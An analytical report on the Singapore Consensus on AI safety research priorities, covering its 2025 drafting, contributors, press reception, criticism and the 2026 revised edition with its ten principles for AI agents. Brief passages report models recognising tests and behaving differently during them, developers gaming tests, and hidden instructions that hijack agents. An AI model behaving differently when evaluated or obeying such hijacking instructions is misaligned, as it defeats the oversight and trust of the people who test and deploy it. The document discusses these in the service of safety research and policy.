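# The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research: reception, criticism and influence, 2025 to 2026

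## What the 2025 document said and who agreed to it

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), by Song, Xue and colleagues, lists scientific and engineering problems that its contributors believe would, if solved, help make advanced AI systems trustworthy, reliable and secure. It appeared on 8 May, after more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials from 11 countries, including the United States and China, met in Singapore for a day on 26 April to discuss a draft. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, organised this International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety with support from the country's digital ministry, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI 2025*. The meeting followed the Paris AI summit of February 2025, where the US and the UK refused to sign the joint declaration, as Davies (2025) recalled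 in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*.

### How the text came about

A committee of eight academics wrote the first draft for consultation. Its members were Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal; Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley; Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore; and Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The committee sent the draft to everyone attending. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the text was revised several times.

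Five people coordinated the writing: Tegmark, Stephen Casper of MIT, Sören Mindermann of Mila, and the IMDA officials Wan Sie Lee and Vanessa Wilfred. The host government was therefore involved in the text as well as the event. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* (Teo, 2025), Singapore's digital minister invited the participants "to co-create a roadmap for global AI safety research".

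The Singapore Consensus builds mainly on the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by Bengio, which reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and which methods might reduce them. General-purpose AI systems, such as the language models behind chatbots, can do, or be adapted to do, a wide range of tasks. Ninety-six experts worked on the review, which came out in January 2025 and recommends no policies. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nominated its advisory panel. The Singapore Consensus describes the review as backed by "33 governments", though strictly that is 30 governments and three international organisations.

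The committee added to this with proposals from 13 other research agendas and frameworks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote some of them, the UK's AI safety institute wrote another, and academic groups wrote most of the rest.

Many of the same people worked on the Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report. Besides Bengio, three of the eight committee members (Russell, Song and Zhang) had been senior advisers to the report. Mindermann was its scientific lead, Casper was one of its writers, and Denise Wong of IMDA represented Singapore on its panel. The agreement between the two documents therefore should not count as two independent groups of experts reaching the same view.

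### The three areas

The Singapore Consensus follows the engineering principle of defence in depth, which holds that no single safeguard is reliable enough, so several layers should each catch some of what the others miss. It sorts the research into risk assessment, development and control.

Risk assessment involves estimating how severe and how likely a harm is. Developers and regulators need these estimates to decide whether a system has crossed a threshold that calls for action, such as becoming able to give substantial help with cyberattacks. Researchers can study how much an AI system helps a person attempting a harmful task by running an uplift study, which compares people who have access to the system with people who do not. The drafters also wanted better measurement in general, because current tests are fragile. Evaluations of an AI system's "values", for example, can give very different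 results depending on simple features of the experiment.

Development covers everything that happens before release, and the Singapore Consensus takes its structure for this area from safety engineering. Engineers first specify how a system should behave and check that this is what people need. They then build the system and verify that it meets the specification. The first step is difficult because a system can meet its specification without doing what people need. For example, a chatbot trained to give answers that users approve of may learn to flatter their opinions. One open question is how to put human intentions into a form that a system can learn from without such side effects.

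Control means watching a system once it is in use and stepping in when it misbehaves. The Singapore Consensus includes familiar tools here, such as usage monitoring and off-switches, along with research on overseeing future systems more capable than the people in charge of them. It also extends control from single systems to AI in society at large. A typical question is what records companies should keep of the actions of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision) so that investigators can reconstruct an accident. Control also includes societal resilience, which is the ability of institutions and infrastructure to withstand failures and misuse that prevention did not stop. The document covers this in a single paragraph at the end.

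The boundaries between the areas are not sharp. Whether a technique belongs to development or control depends on what counts as the system. Song and colleagues give the example of an external filter that blocks questions about biological weapons, which can be classified differently depending on whether it is considered part of the system.

### What rivals could share

The document's most politically important idea is the "area of mutual interest", meaning safety research and information that a company or country would benefit from sharing even with its competitors. Song and colleagues compare AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on aviation safety information and standards. They reason that some safety knowledge gives its owner hardly any competitive advantage, while an accident anywhere harms the whole industry.

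The Singapore Consensus first names risk thresholds as an area where developers might cooperate, since they could agree on what level of danger requires action without revealing how their models work. It also lists certain verification mechanisms (technical ways to check that another party is keeping its word), risk-management standards and some risk evaluations. It describes these only as "potential" areas and contains no plan for sharing anything in particular.

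The analysis behind this comes from *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), published in the same month as the Singapore meeting. Bengio and Mindermann were among its co-authors. The paper cites a Cold War precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

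Bucknall and colleagues described the risks a state takes by cooperating on AI safety. Joint work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do deliberate harm, such as hiding a backdoor in shared software. They found research on verification mechanisms and shared protocols particularly suitable for cooperation, given these risks.

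The Singapore list is broader than that, and risk evaluation is the item most open to question. Bucknall and colleagues warn that testing whether a model can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons may involve information that bears on national security. The Singapore drafters partly accepted the point. They thought developers should warn each other about newly discovered dangers, but that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model could be too sensitive to share. The Boeing comparison therefore applies better to sharing warnings about known faults than to sharing the tests that found them.

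### What "consensus" meant

The report covers only technical research, mainly on general-purpose AI, and leaves out research on AI policy. Song and colleagues describe this technical research as work on making AI more trustworthy "rather than merely more powerful". The drafters add that technical solutions are "necessary but not sufficient" for safety, because the outcome will also depend on whether institutions study the risks and use the solutions. In her speech, Teo had told the participants that they would discuss how to turn safety research into "real, effective policy", so it is a little awkward that the report does not cover that step.

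The report has no legal status. According to a note beside their names, the contributors gave their views "in their individual capacities", and these views do not necessarily reflect those of their organisations. No government or company signed the report, and it obliges no one to fund a project, run a test or share a result. In the successor edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call the Singapore Consensus a scientific consensus and "not a policy document".

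The contributors did not agree about how dangerous AI is. The Singapore Consensus notes that expert opinion varies greatly on whether advanced systems might escape human control altogether, with some calling it implausible and others likely, and treats this disagreement as a reason to study the question. The contributors did agree that certain lines of research are worth pursuing, a weaker claim than agreement on the size of the risk, and one that sceptics and pessimists can both accept. The report describes no vote and no threshold of support for including a topic. Its stated aim was to bring together points of "broad consensus", and its drafters tried to accommodate suggestions from academia, industry and civil society.

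The host's descriptions of the report range from modest to ambitious. On the Singapore Conference on AI's website, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes it as a living document, open to further views, and as a foundation for discussion between scientists and policymakers. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, on the OECD's AI website, IMDA officials presented it as a "globally aligned research roadmap" that would ensure that local systems follow international best practice. A list of research topics cannot ensure that, and this one contains no practices for local developers to follow.

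### Who was on the list

The report names 113 different contributors, including the committee. It gives each person's affiliation but few job titles, so readers cannot tell whether a company sent a junior researcher or someone with authority over its safety work. The table shows the affiliations that matter most for judging whether the consensus was "global".

| Group | Affiliations in the 2025 list (number of people) |
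|---|---|
| Large Western AI developers | Google DeepMind (4), Microsoft Research (2), OpenAI (2), Anthropic (1), Meta (1), xAI (1) |
| Chinese institutions | Tsinghua University (8), Chinese Academy of Sciences (2), Shanghai AI Laboratory (2), Concordia AI (2), Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (1) |
| AI safety institutes | United Kingdom (3), Japan (2), South Korea (2), France (1), Singapore (1) |
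| Singapore government bodies | IMDA (4), Ministry of Digital Development and Information (2), Cyber Security Agency (1) |
| International and EU bodies | EU AI Office (1), OECD (1) |

The list of contributors includes staff from five AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. It also includes staff from other public bodies outside Singapore, among them the EU AI Office and a Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate, whose country the list does not give. Like the other contributors, all of these staff took part as individuals.

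The Chinese participants were universities, research institutes and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. No Chinese ministry or large commercial developer, such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, appears. The Boeing comparison suggests agreement between competing companies, but in 2025 that agreement was among staff of Western firms.

The list includes no US federal body, and its only American government office is the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation. RAND, a private nonprofit research organisation that does much work for the federal government, had one contributor. The other American participants were universities, companies and other nonprofits. The 13 additional sources did include federal guidance, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the US Commerce Department. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 had a Commerce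 Department official on its advisory panel. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), published in February 2026, no longer listed the United States among the countries that nominated panel members.

The contributors were scientists, policy specialists, company staff and officials, though Davies described those who attended as "leaders from 11 countries". The report does not list the 11 countries.

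The report came out as an academic paper in June 2025. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025) has 86 authors once repeated names are removed, fewer than the report's list of contributors. The contributors from Anthropic and Meta are not among them, nor are the two from Japan's AI safety institute. They may be missing for a mundane reason, such as an unanswered email or an employer's rule about publications. Anyone who cites the Singapore Consensus as something that Anthropic or Meta agreed to is relying on one employee's name in the list of contributors, under a note that the employee was not speaking for the company.

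## First reactions in 2025

Much of the early praise for the Singapore Consensus presented it as an answer to the disagreement at the AI Action Summit in Paris three months earlier, where the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the closing declaration. How well it answered that disagreement depends on what the governments had disagreed about.

### The disagreement in Paris

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. The series had begun in 2023 with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the change from "safety" to "action" reflected the French government's wish to talk about investment and AI adoption. In *France's AI Action Summit*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, Laura Caroli counted 61 countries and regional blocs among the signatories. They made modest commitments,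 agreeing to launch a platform for public-interest AI and a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. Caroli found that AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents.

China and Singapore signed the Paris AI summit declaration, as Concordia AI reported in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The US and Britain refused, for different reasons. US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", as Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*. According to Caroli, the Americans reportedly also disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and its mentions of inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Britain objected that the text avoided hard questions. A government spokesperson said that Britain "agreed with much of" the declaration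 but found too little in it on global governance and national security, according to Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*.

Some of the people most worried about AI also disliked the declaration. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Max Tegmark co-founded, urged countries not to sign because it considered the text vague and unambitious. A refusal to sign was therefore weak evidence of disagreement about AI safety and better evidence of attitudes to regulation and international bodies.

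### What Tegmark and Xue claimed

Tegmark told Davies, who covered the Singapore report for Euronews, that the Paris summit had left "a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety", and that Singapore's government "was clever to say yes, there is an agreement". He thought companies had sent staff to Singapore because they could share their safety concerns without sharing their "secret sauce". He also thought rival governments had a similar interest, since they do not want "nuclear blow-ups" in each other's countries. (A Euronews pull quote credits this last remark to Xue Lan, but the article text attributes it to Tegmark.) He hoped that before the next summit, in India, governments would start to treat AI like biotechnology, where new drugs must pass trials before they go on sale.

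Xue said the report was "a promising sign that the global community is coming together" in "an era of geopolitical fragmentation". Davies introduced him as a dean at Tsinghua University who had attended the conference, and Tegmark as a contributor to the report. The article did not say that both had sat on the committee that drafted the report, or that Tegmark had also coordinated the writing, so its readers could not have known that the two men were praising their own work.

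Xue's comments are somewhat more significant because of his position in China. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes him as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He is also a leading figure in the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions that made its public debut at the Paris summit as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. Its main role is to represent China in international discussions of AI. At least 11 of the 15 contributors to the Singapore Consensus from Chinese institutions worked at Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory or the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, all members of this network.

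Singer and colleagues found the association's claim of government support credible, but they could not establish how the two were related. They suspected that Beijing backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions, and that economic growth remained the leadership's first priority. Xue was speaking as someone the government listens to, not on its behalf.

### Press coverage and the missing outsiders

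The report received little coverage, and most of it was summary. MLex, a regulatory news service, published a short notice, *Global AI experts chart roadmap for AI safety in Singapore-led consensus* (2025), on the day the report came out and labelled it "Official Statement". Davies's article had the phrase "a global consensus for AI safety" in its headline, but it quoted only Tegmark and Xue.

The Decoder's headline, *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems*, was more accurate. The technology site said the report intentionally left out political questions and focused more on oversight than on developing new models. It also noted that the proposed methods for building systems with guaranteed safety, such as checking a program mathematically against its specification, were "still in their early stages". Like Euronews, it highlighted the argument that competitors share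 an interest in some safety measures.

ZDNET (2025) called the report a landmark but noted that OpenAI and the other large developers were disclosing less and less to the public. If companies can share safety information with little disadvantage to themselves, as Tegmark argued, one would expect them to be publishing more of it. Their growing secrecy does not refute him, since a company might hide how it trains its models and still warn others about dangers. But it makes sending a researcher to a one-day meeting weak evidence of a company's willingness to share.

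AI companies said little about the Singapore Consensus. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had publicly called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity", but similar comments on the Consensus from him or the heads of other large developers are hard to find. Comments are also hard to find from Chinese institutions, apart from statements by people who took part, and from researchers who were not in Singapore. The claim that companies wanted to share their concerns came from Tegmark, who does not work for an AI company.

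Even the early efforts to collect criticism came from organisations involved in the report. *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, an undated notice for a workshop in Singapore, invited "diverse voices" to discuss what was working and what was missing. The workshop's organisers, Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub, all had staff among the report's contributors. IMDA, which had helped to write the report, supported the event.

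One independent commentator focused more on Singapore than on the document. Jet Damazo-Santos of MLex argued in *In Singapore, AI safety was never off the table* (2025) that the city-state had quietly made itself "a neutral hub" for work on safety while attention elsewhere swung between AI's opportunities and its risks. This is a fairly modest claim about diplomacy, since a country can host a discussion well even if the participants don't later agree about policy.

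### The ministers' roundtable

Singapore was partly responsible for the ministers' interest in the report, because it had planned from the start to put the report before other governments. When Teo opened the April meeting, she said she hoped it would "serve as a bridge to policy discussions", and she mentioned a roundtable of digital ministers to be held a month later.

The closed-door roundtable took place on 28 May, during the Asia Tech x Singapore technology summit. Teo chaired it and released the official account, *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable* (2025). She wrote that ministers and senior officials from "18 countries and international organisations" attended. She did not name the 18 or say how many were countries, so the summary does not show whether the United States or China attended.

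A chair's summary is the chair's own account of a meeting, and the other participants neither sign it nor are bound by it. Teo still chose her verbs with some care. She wrote that participants "agreed" on general points, such as the pressing need to understand AI and its risks, and "appreciated" a presentation by technical experts on the three research areas. She wrote that they "acknowledged" the Singapore Consensus as an important document "to drive future global conversations", which is well short of adopting it.

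Teo's summary comes closest to policy in its passage on funding. Participants stressed the need for joint research by industry and universities, with government funding and incentives for safety-focused development. Teo gave no sums or deadlines and did not report that any government had offered to pay. Participants also discussed incident reporting and impact assessments as practical next steps, and the needs of small states with few resources for AI safety.

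One point of agreement in Teo's summary closely resembles a passage in the introduction to the Singapore Consensus, which says that a trusted ecosystem helps people "embrace AI with confidence" and gives "maximal space for innovation". According to the summary, participants agreed that such an ecosystem helps citizens "embrace AI with confidence" while providing "optimal room for business innovation". Ministers may well have held this uncontroversial view. But Singapore's officials contributed to both texts, so the wording was probably Singapore's, and the summary is poor evidence of how other governments would have expressed the view.

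### The article on the OECD's website

IMDA officials made the host's fullest case for the report in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's AI website. They wrote it as members of the OECD's network of AI experts, with a disclaimer that the opinions are their own and not necessarily the OECD's. The article is undated but probably appeared before October 2025, because it lists ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and Timor-Leste became the eleventh that month.

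The officials' promise of a roadmap to international best practice was overstated. They also claimed that the Consensus could give governments and developers a common language for working together across borders, and build expertise by encouraging universities to take up safety research. The claim about expertise is plausible, since a university department new to the field could use the list to choose a topic.

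The IMDA officials' "common language" claim is partly right. The report has a glossary, and it would help if officials in Jakarta and Hanoi meant the same thing by "verification". However, Song and colleagues wrote that their definitions "simply specify how we use various terms in this report", and did not claim they were better than anyone else's. The IMDA officials also thought a common language would help ASEAN countries coordinate regulation, but the report offers no guidance on that because it leaves out policy research.

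The officials based their argument for Southeast Asia on the region's young populations, fast-growing economies and high mobile and internet use. People there will need to trust AI as governments bring it into healthcare, education and public services, and the officials argued that research done before products reach the region should take its needs into account. That is reasonable, but the contributor list seems to name no institution from any Southeast Asian country other than Singapore, so it is hard to see how the report could have represented those needs.

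The article's better examples come from Singapore's other work. The country chairs ASEAN's working group on AI governance, which has issued guides for organisations that build or use AI. Singapore also organised a red-teaming challenge, in which participants deliberately tried to make advanced AI models misbehave, to test them in the region's languages and against its values. Experts from Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam took part. The officials wrote that Southeast Asia also needs to align on areas of governance beyond the research priorities.

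### Scientists' agreement and states' agreement

Tegmark's claim that people agree about AI safety could mean that scientists agree on what to study or that states agree on what to do. Davies reported that Tegmark saw a consensus "between governments and tech firms", which goes further than agreement among scientists on what to study.

There is good but limited evidence that scientists agreed on what to study, because people with very different views put their names to one list. The contributors came from both the United States and China, and they included staff of companies racing to build more powerful AI and of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants that race stopped. But according to the conference website, the document "aims to demonstrate substantial consensus", so the organisers set out to show agreement rather than measure it. They did not survey researchers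 outside the meeting.

There is almost no evidence that states agreed on what to do. No government signed the report, and the roundtable produced only the host's summary. Three people from Britain's AI safety institute contributed to the report in a personal capacity, less than three months after their government had refused to sign the Paris summit declaration. Their participation is consistent with that refusal, because the government had wanted a firmer text on security and had never objected to safety research.

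The American case is similar. Vance's objections in Paris concerned regulation and what he called ideological bias. An official who shared them all could still have supported research on testing AI systems or detecting when they misbehave. The drafters in Singapore reached agreement partly by leaving out the subjects that had divided governments in Paris. This was a sensible way to produce a useful document, but the agreement is not evidence that those divisions had narrowed.

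China's leaders expressed related concerns at the time. On 25 April, the day before the Singapore meeting, the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24 top officials, held its first study session on AI since 2018. President Xi Jinping spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges", and the official account included a call for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025). These measures resemble parts of the Singapore report's section on control. In the same speech, Xi called for a competitive edge in AI and self-reliance in advanced chips. The session was not a response to the report, which came out later. Sharing concerns with the United States also does not mean that China agreed with it about what to do.

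Tegmark and Xue could reply that scientists agree first and governments follow. Singer and colleagues offer some support for this in their account of how Chinese experts attended the Bletchley summit, signed international statements on AI risk and brought ideas home. One result was the association launched in Paris about 15 months after Bletchley. As of June 2025, unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test advanced models itself.

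## Criticisms and the revised edition of July 2026

No named critic seems to have examined the Singapore Consensus at length in a journal, a think-tank paper or a newsletter. The most pointed public complaint is a forum comment about the 2026 edition by someone who had only skimmed it. The commenter thought the priorities were too broad and most had little to do with the most extreme risks. Two other objections, that the report binds nobody and that it leaves out policy and incentives, are inferences from the text, and so is most of the detailed case that it is too broad. The drafters conceded part of this criticism in July 2026, when they published a revised and enlarged edition.

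### From the workshop to the new edition

Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub had invited criticism at their workshop in Singapore. They planned small-group discussions of which priorities remained urgent, what the 2025 report had overlooked and what the next edition should emphasise. Thirty-eight people had signed up. The workshop's date is unclear, but one of the organisers' questions, "What's changed since 2025?", suggests late 2025 or early 2026. The organisers do not seem to have published any results, so outsiders cannot check whether a complaint made there changed the text. In their notice, they offered participants influence over priorities that "will guide funding and policy decisions across the world", although the document has no legal force.

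The organisers were at least well placed to pass criticism on. Brian Tse of Concordia AI sat on the steering committee for the new edition, and his colleague Oskar Galeev was one of its three lead writers. All eight members of the 2025 committee stayed on. The six newcomers included Wan Sie Lee of IMDA and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by large AI developers. The revision was therefore largely the work of people revising their own report, though the committee now also had members from the host government and industry.

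Bengio and colleagues count more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, up from 11 countries in 2025. Staff of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei contributed, whereas the 2025 list had nobody from China's large technology companies. Two contributors came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry. The list still includes no US federal body, and it has nobody from xAI, which had one contributor in 2025. As before, everyone took part as an individual. The drafters acknowledge that they wrote in English and that the contributors came from only some parts of the world.

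### What changed in the report

Societal resilience had only a single paragraph in the 2025 report. Bengio and colleagues made it a fourth research area in the revised edition because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

Part of this growth comes from the study of the wider AI ecosystem, which includes tracing AI-generated images and harmful models to their source and was previously in the chapter on control. The newer material covers AI agents and how companies use their own models before release. Developers now use unreleased models to build new ones and to run safety tests, and the drafters want ways to measure how much they do this. The drafters also want governments and companies to prepare for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and they think that preparing for AI-enabled terrorism may be crucial within months.

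The drafters sort the research into seven policy areas under the heading "Implications for policymakers", where they also state that the report is not a policy document.

| Policy area | One of its research priorities |
|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Tools that help defenders repair vulnerabilities faster |
| Biological and chemical security | Screening of commercial orders for DNA |
| Child safety and image-based abuse | Shared filters that remove abuse images from training data |
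| Mental health and consumer protection | Real-world trials of how AI affects users' mental health |
| AI agents in the economy | Defences against hidden instructions that hijack an agent |
| Open-weight models, which anyone can download | Tests of what a model can do after someone retrains it for harm |
| Loss of control and oversight of AI development | Tests that still work when a model can recognise them |

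### Too broad to guide choices

A funder with a limited budget needs to know what to support first and what to leave out. The organisers set themselves a similar standard in their online introduction to the report by Song and colleagues, writing that the field needs research areas that are "broadly agreed to be valuable, and prioritised". IMDA officials also insisted in *Strengthening global AI Safety* that the document was more than a list of ideas.

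The section on audits and benchmarks is a fair test of this, because AI companies and safety institutes already do a lot of this work. The 2025 report, coordinated by Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025), covers the subject in a single paragraph. It lists research directions including better evaluations, automated evaluations that change over time, technical "red lines", and ways to turn research findings into standard test procedures. It also warns that developers may game tests unless the materials are kept secure. Almost any project on AI testing would fit this paragraph, which gives no ranking, budget, deadline or responsible body.

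The matching section of the 2026 edition is several times as long, partly because it now includes dangerous capabilities, which had their own section in 2025. Bengio and colleagues are more specific about what has gone wrong with testing. Some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for developers, saw so many signs of this in one of Anthropic's Claude models that it concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned (behaved as its developers intended).

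The new section also gives practical advice, for example that an evaluation report should record the version of the system and the method the testers used to draw out its abilities. It comes close to setting a deadline, since the drafters think that better tests for dangerous capabilities may be critical within several months. But the section still has no ranking or budget, and makes nobody responsible for the work.

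The drafters had good reason not to rank the research. They admit in their conclusion that the contributors did not all agree on how to prioritise it. A single ranking would suit few readers anyway, because a government worried about bioterrorism and a company that sells AI agents need different things. However, the pages for policymakers refer to a "shared, prioritised research agenda", which is more than the conclusion supports.

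The 2026 edition is most useful to a funder where the drafters judge how well particular methods work. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed text about biological hazards from a model's training data. The model was then more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as models treated only after training. By contrast, the best methods for making a finished model forget dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining.

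The revised edition is also less positive about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand a model's internal workings. In 2025 Tegmark and colleagues wrote that such techniques "uniquely allow for assessments of internal model cognition". The revised edition says it is unclear how much practical value they add beyond simpler methods. Judgments like this could help a funder choose between two proposals, though they do not amount to a ranking.

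### Nothing binds anyone

Neither edition is binding on companies or governments. Eileen Donahoe, a former US ambassador to the UN Human Rights Council, has made a similar complaint about AI governance in general, though not about the Singapore report itself. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, a summary of a discussion among specialists, she described the problem as fragmented, non-binding risk management across jurisdictions.

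The obvious reply is that scientists cannot bind governments, and that many contributors could not have taken part if doing so had committed their employers. Some of the research might also make binding agreements easier to reach. Both editions include among their priorities hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are tools built into computer hardware that could show who is running what, and on what scale. A state could use them to prove that it was keeping a promise without revealing how its models work. Engineers still have to make these tools efficient and fit them into existing data centres, and states would have to want a binding agreement.

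The 2026 edition has more examples of what competitors could share voluntarily. Filters that keep instructions for biological weapons out of training data are a good example, since they are easy to share and no developer gains from training on such instructions. Bengio and colleagues also appealed to the leaders of the main AI powers and companies to agree on sharing information and research, but proposed no text for them to sign. They came closer to assigning responsibilities in the companion report on AI agents.

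### Ten principles for AI agents

Bengio and colleagues wrote the companion report in response to the rapid spread of agents in 2025 and early 2026. An agent can do more damage than a chatbot because it acts directly on other systems and gives people fewer chances to step in. They collected practices from AI companies, academic research and government guidance, and organised them under ten principles.

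| Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | Give an agent only the access that its current task needs |
| Traceable identity | Make it possible to establish which agent acted, and for whom |
| Auditability | Keep secure records of what an agent did |
| Validated deployment | Test an agent before release and introduce it in stages |
| Adversarial resilience | Prepare for attacks, including those through tools and other agents |
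| Multi-agent stability | Prevent errors from spreading and growing among agents |
| Runtime assurance | Detect and contain an agent that drifts from its authorised behaviour |
| Interruptibility | Keep a means of stopping an agent that it cannot disable |
| Legibility | Let people follow an agent's reasoning and decisions |
| Human oversight | Have a person review high-stakes or irreversible actions |

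Under the guidance on least privilege, for example, the company that builds an agent should limit its permissions to those needed for the current task. The organisation that uses the agent should decide which further actions need fresh approval, and the cloud provider should supply an isolated environment for it to run in. This is much more specific about who should do what than anything in the 2025 report, although it is still only advice.

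Least privilege is also among the most widely supported principles. IMDA recommends it in Singapore's own guidance, and China's industry ministry has advised organisations not to give agents administrator rights. OpenAI's coding agent has no network access by default. Anthropic considers it necessary to restrict both file and network access, because a compromised agent could use one to escape limits on the other.

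Human oversight is less settled. Anthropic and Perplexity, another AI company, have warned of "approval fatigue", in which people who get many permission requests start approving them without looking. Anthropic found that experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted their agents more often. Asking a person to confirm every step may therefore be a worse safeguard than asking only about a few important ones.

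Bengio and colleagues treat the independent adoption of similar practices as a sign of convergence. Such adoption shows that many organisations find a practice sensible, but it is weak evidence that the practice prevents accidents. Some of the frameworks cited in the report also come from organisations that helped to write it, including IMDA, Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Bengio and colleagues call their findings exploratory. They also leave out agents that work exactly as their engineers built them but pursue the wrong goals, one of the main fears of people who worry about losing control of AI.

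### Incentives and accountability

The 2026 edition is the best source for the objection that the report neglects incentives. Bengio and colleagues write that many recent AI incidents "have been preventable with existing methods". They add that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers to use them.

The drafters do not say how many incidents they mean. In the chapter on development, they write more cautiously that *some* incidents were *likely* preventable with established techniques, such as monitoring and red-teaming. AI-made sexual images fit that description well, however. Most closed models from reputable developers refuse requests to undress people in photographs, while some other commercial providers have no effective safeguards against them. Those providers could copy the reputable developers' safeguards without a new scientific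 discovery.

Bengio and colleagues call the science on child safety comparatively mature and see standardisation and adoption as the main constraints. This weakens the case for research as the answer to some common harms. The case is stronger where no adequate method exists. For example, a company that uses one AI system to supervise another has no reliable way to verify the supervisor.

The new edition still excludes policy research, but it goes further than the 2025 remark that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient. It calls for research on why companies fail to apply safeguards they already have. It also calls on policymakers to set up reporting requirements that would give researchers better evidence about what developers do. It mentions insurance and liability as possible incentives for safer agents, but describes the methods for pricing failures and assigning responsibility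 as immature.

Singapore's digital minister had discussed the same problem in February 2026. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, Teo (2026) compared AI products to an IKEA couch. The company may have tested the couch by having it jumped on 25,000 times, so parents do not need to test it at home. Teo thought it was likewise unreasonable to expect AI users to impose safety conditions themselves.

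She wanted policymakers to work out where requirements should be mandatory and where industries could set their own, and mentioned discussions in Davos about insurance and incentives for developers. She also warned that badly targeted rules could give citizens a false sense of protection. As an example of a targeted rule, she cited a 2025 Singapore law that requires online services to remove harmful content after someone notifies them. The law places a duty on a particular kind of company, which neither edition of the Singapore Consensus can do.

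### Extreme risks and everyday harms

The forum commenter compared the seven policy areas with what might come out of a meeting of people chiefly worried about existential risks, meaning those that threaten human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The commenter thought that most of the seven areas have nothing to do with reducing such risks, that the leading proposals are too general, and that the organisers should have chosen participants who took existential risk more seriously. The commenter admitted to knowing very little about the project. This is one person's quick impression, but other public reactions to the 2026 edition from outside the group that wrote it are hard to find.

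The complaint is partly right. Child safety, mental health and the reliability of commercial agents mostly do not concern existential risk, and loss of control comes last on the list (the drafters do not say whether the order matters). But biological security includes pandemic-scale threats, and the areas on cyber misuse and open-weight models are also relevant to very large disasters. Some proposals are also quite specific, such as screening DNA orders.

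The main text addresses the commenter's concerns more than the seven headings suggest. It calls for research on whether and how soon AI could speed up its own development beyond what society can manage. However, the new edition has no equivalent of the 2025 report's entry on corrigibility, the study of how to build powerful systems that let people correct them or shut them down, although the companion report covers off-switches for today's agents.

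Teo made the best case for including everyday harms, five months before the new edition came out. Speaking about Southeast Asia, she argued for an approach that addresses "near and present dangers". Otherwise, she said, the conversation might feel too theoretical, and countries would lose interest before they had built the foundations of cooperation. She said almost every policymaker she met was very upset about harmful AI-generated images, because constituents kept complaining about them. She named cybersecurity as the other subject likely to hold her colleagues' attention.

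The scale of the harm supports her. Bengio and colleagues cite a UNICEF estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries reported in a single year that someone had turned their images into sexual deepfakes. A minister would find it hard to justify discussing only hypothetical disasters when so many children have already been harmed.

Teo has a stake in this, since her government hosts the meetings and wants its neighbours to take part. She and the commenter could both be right, because her argument is about what will keep politicians interested and the commenter's is about which risks matter most. A list that draws ministers into a discussion may still be a poor guide for someone funding work to prevent human extinction.

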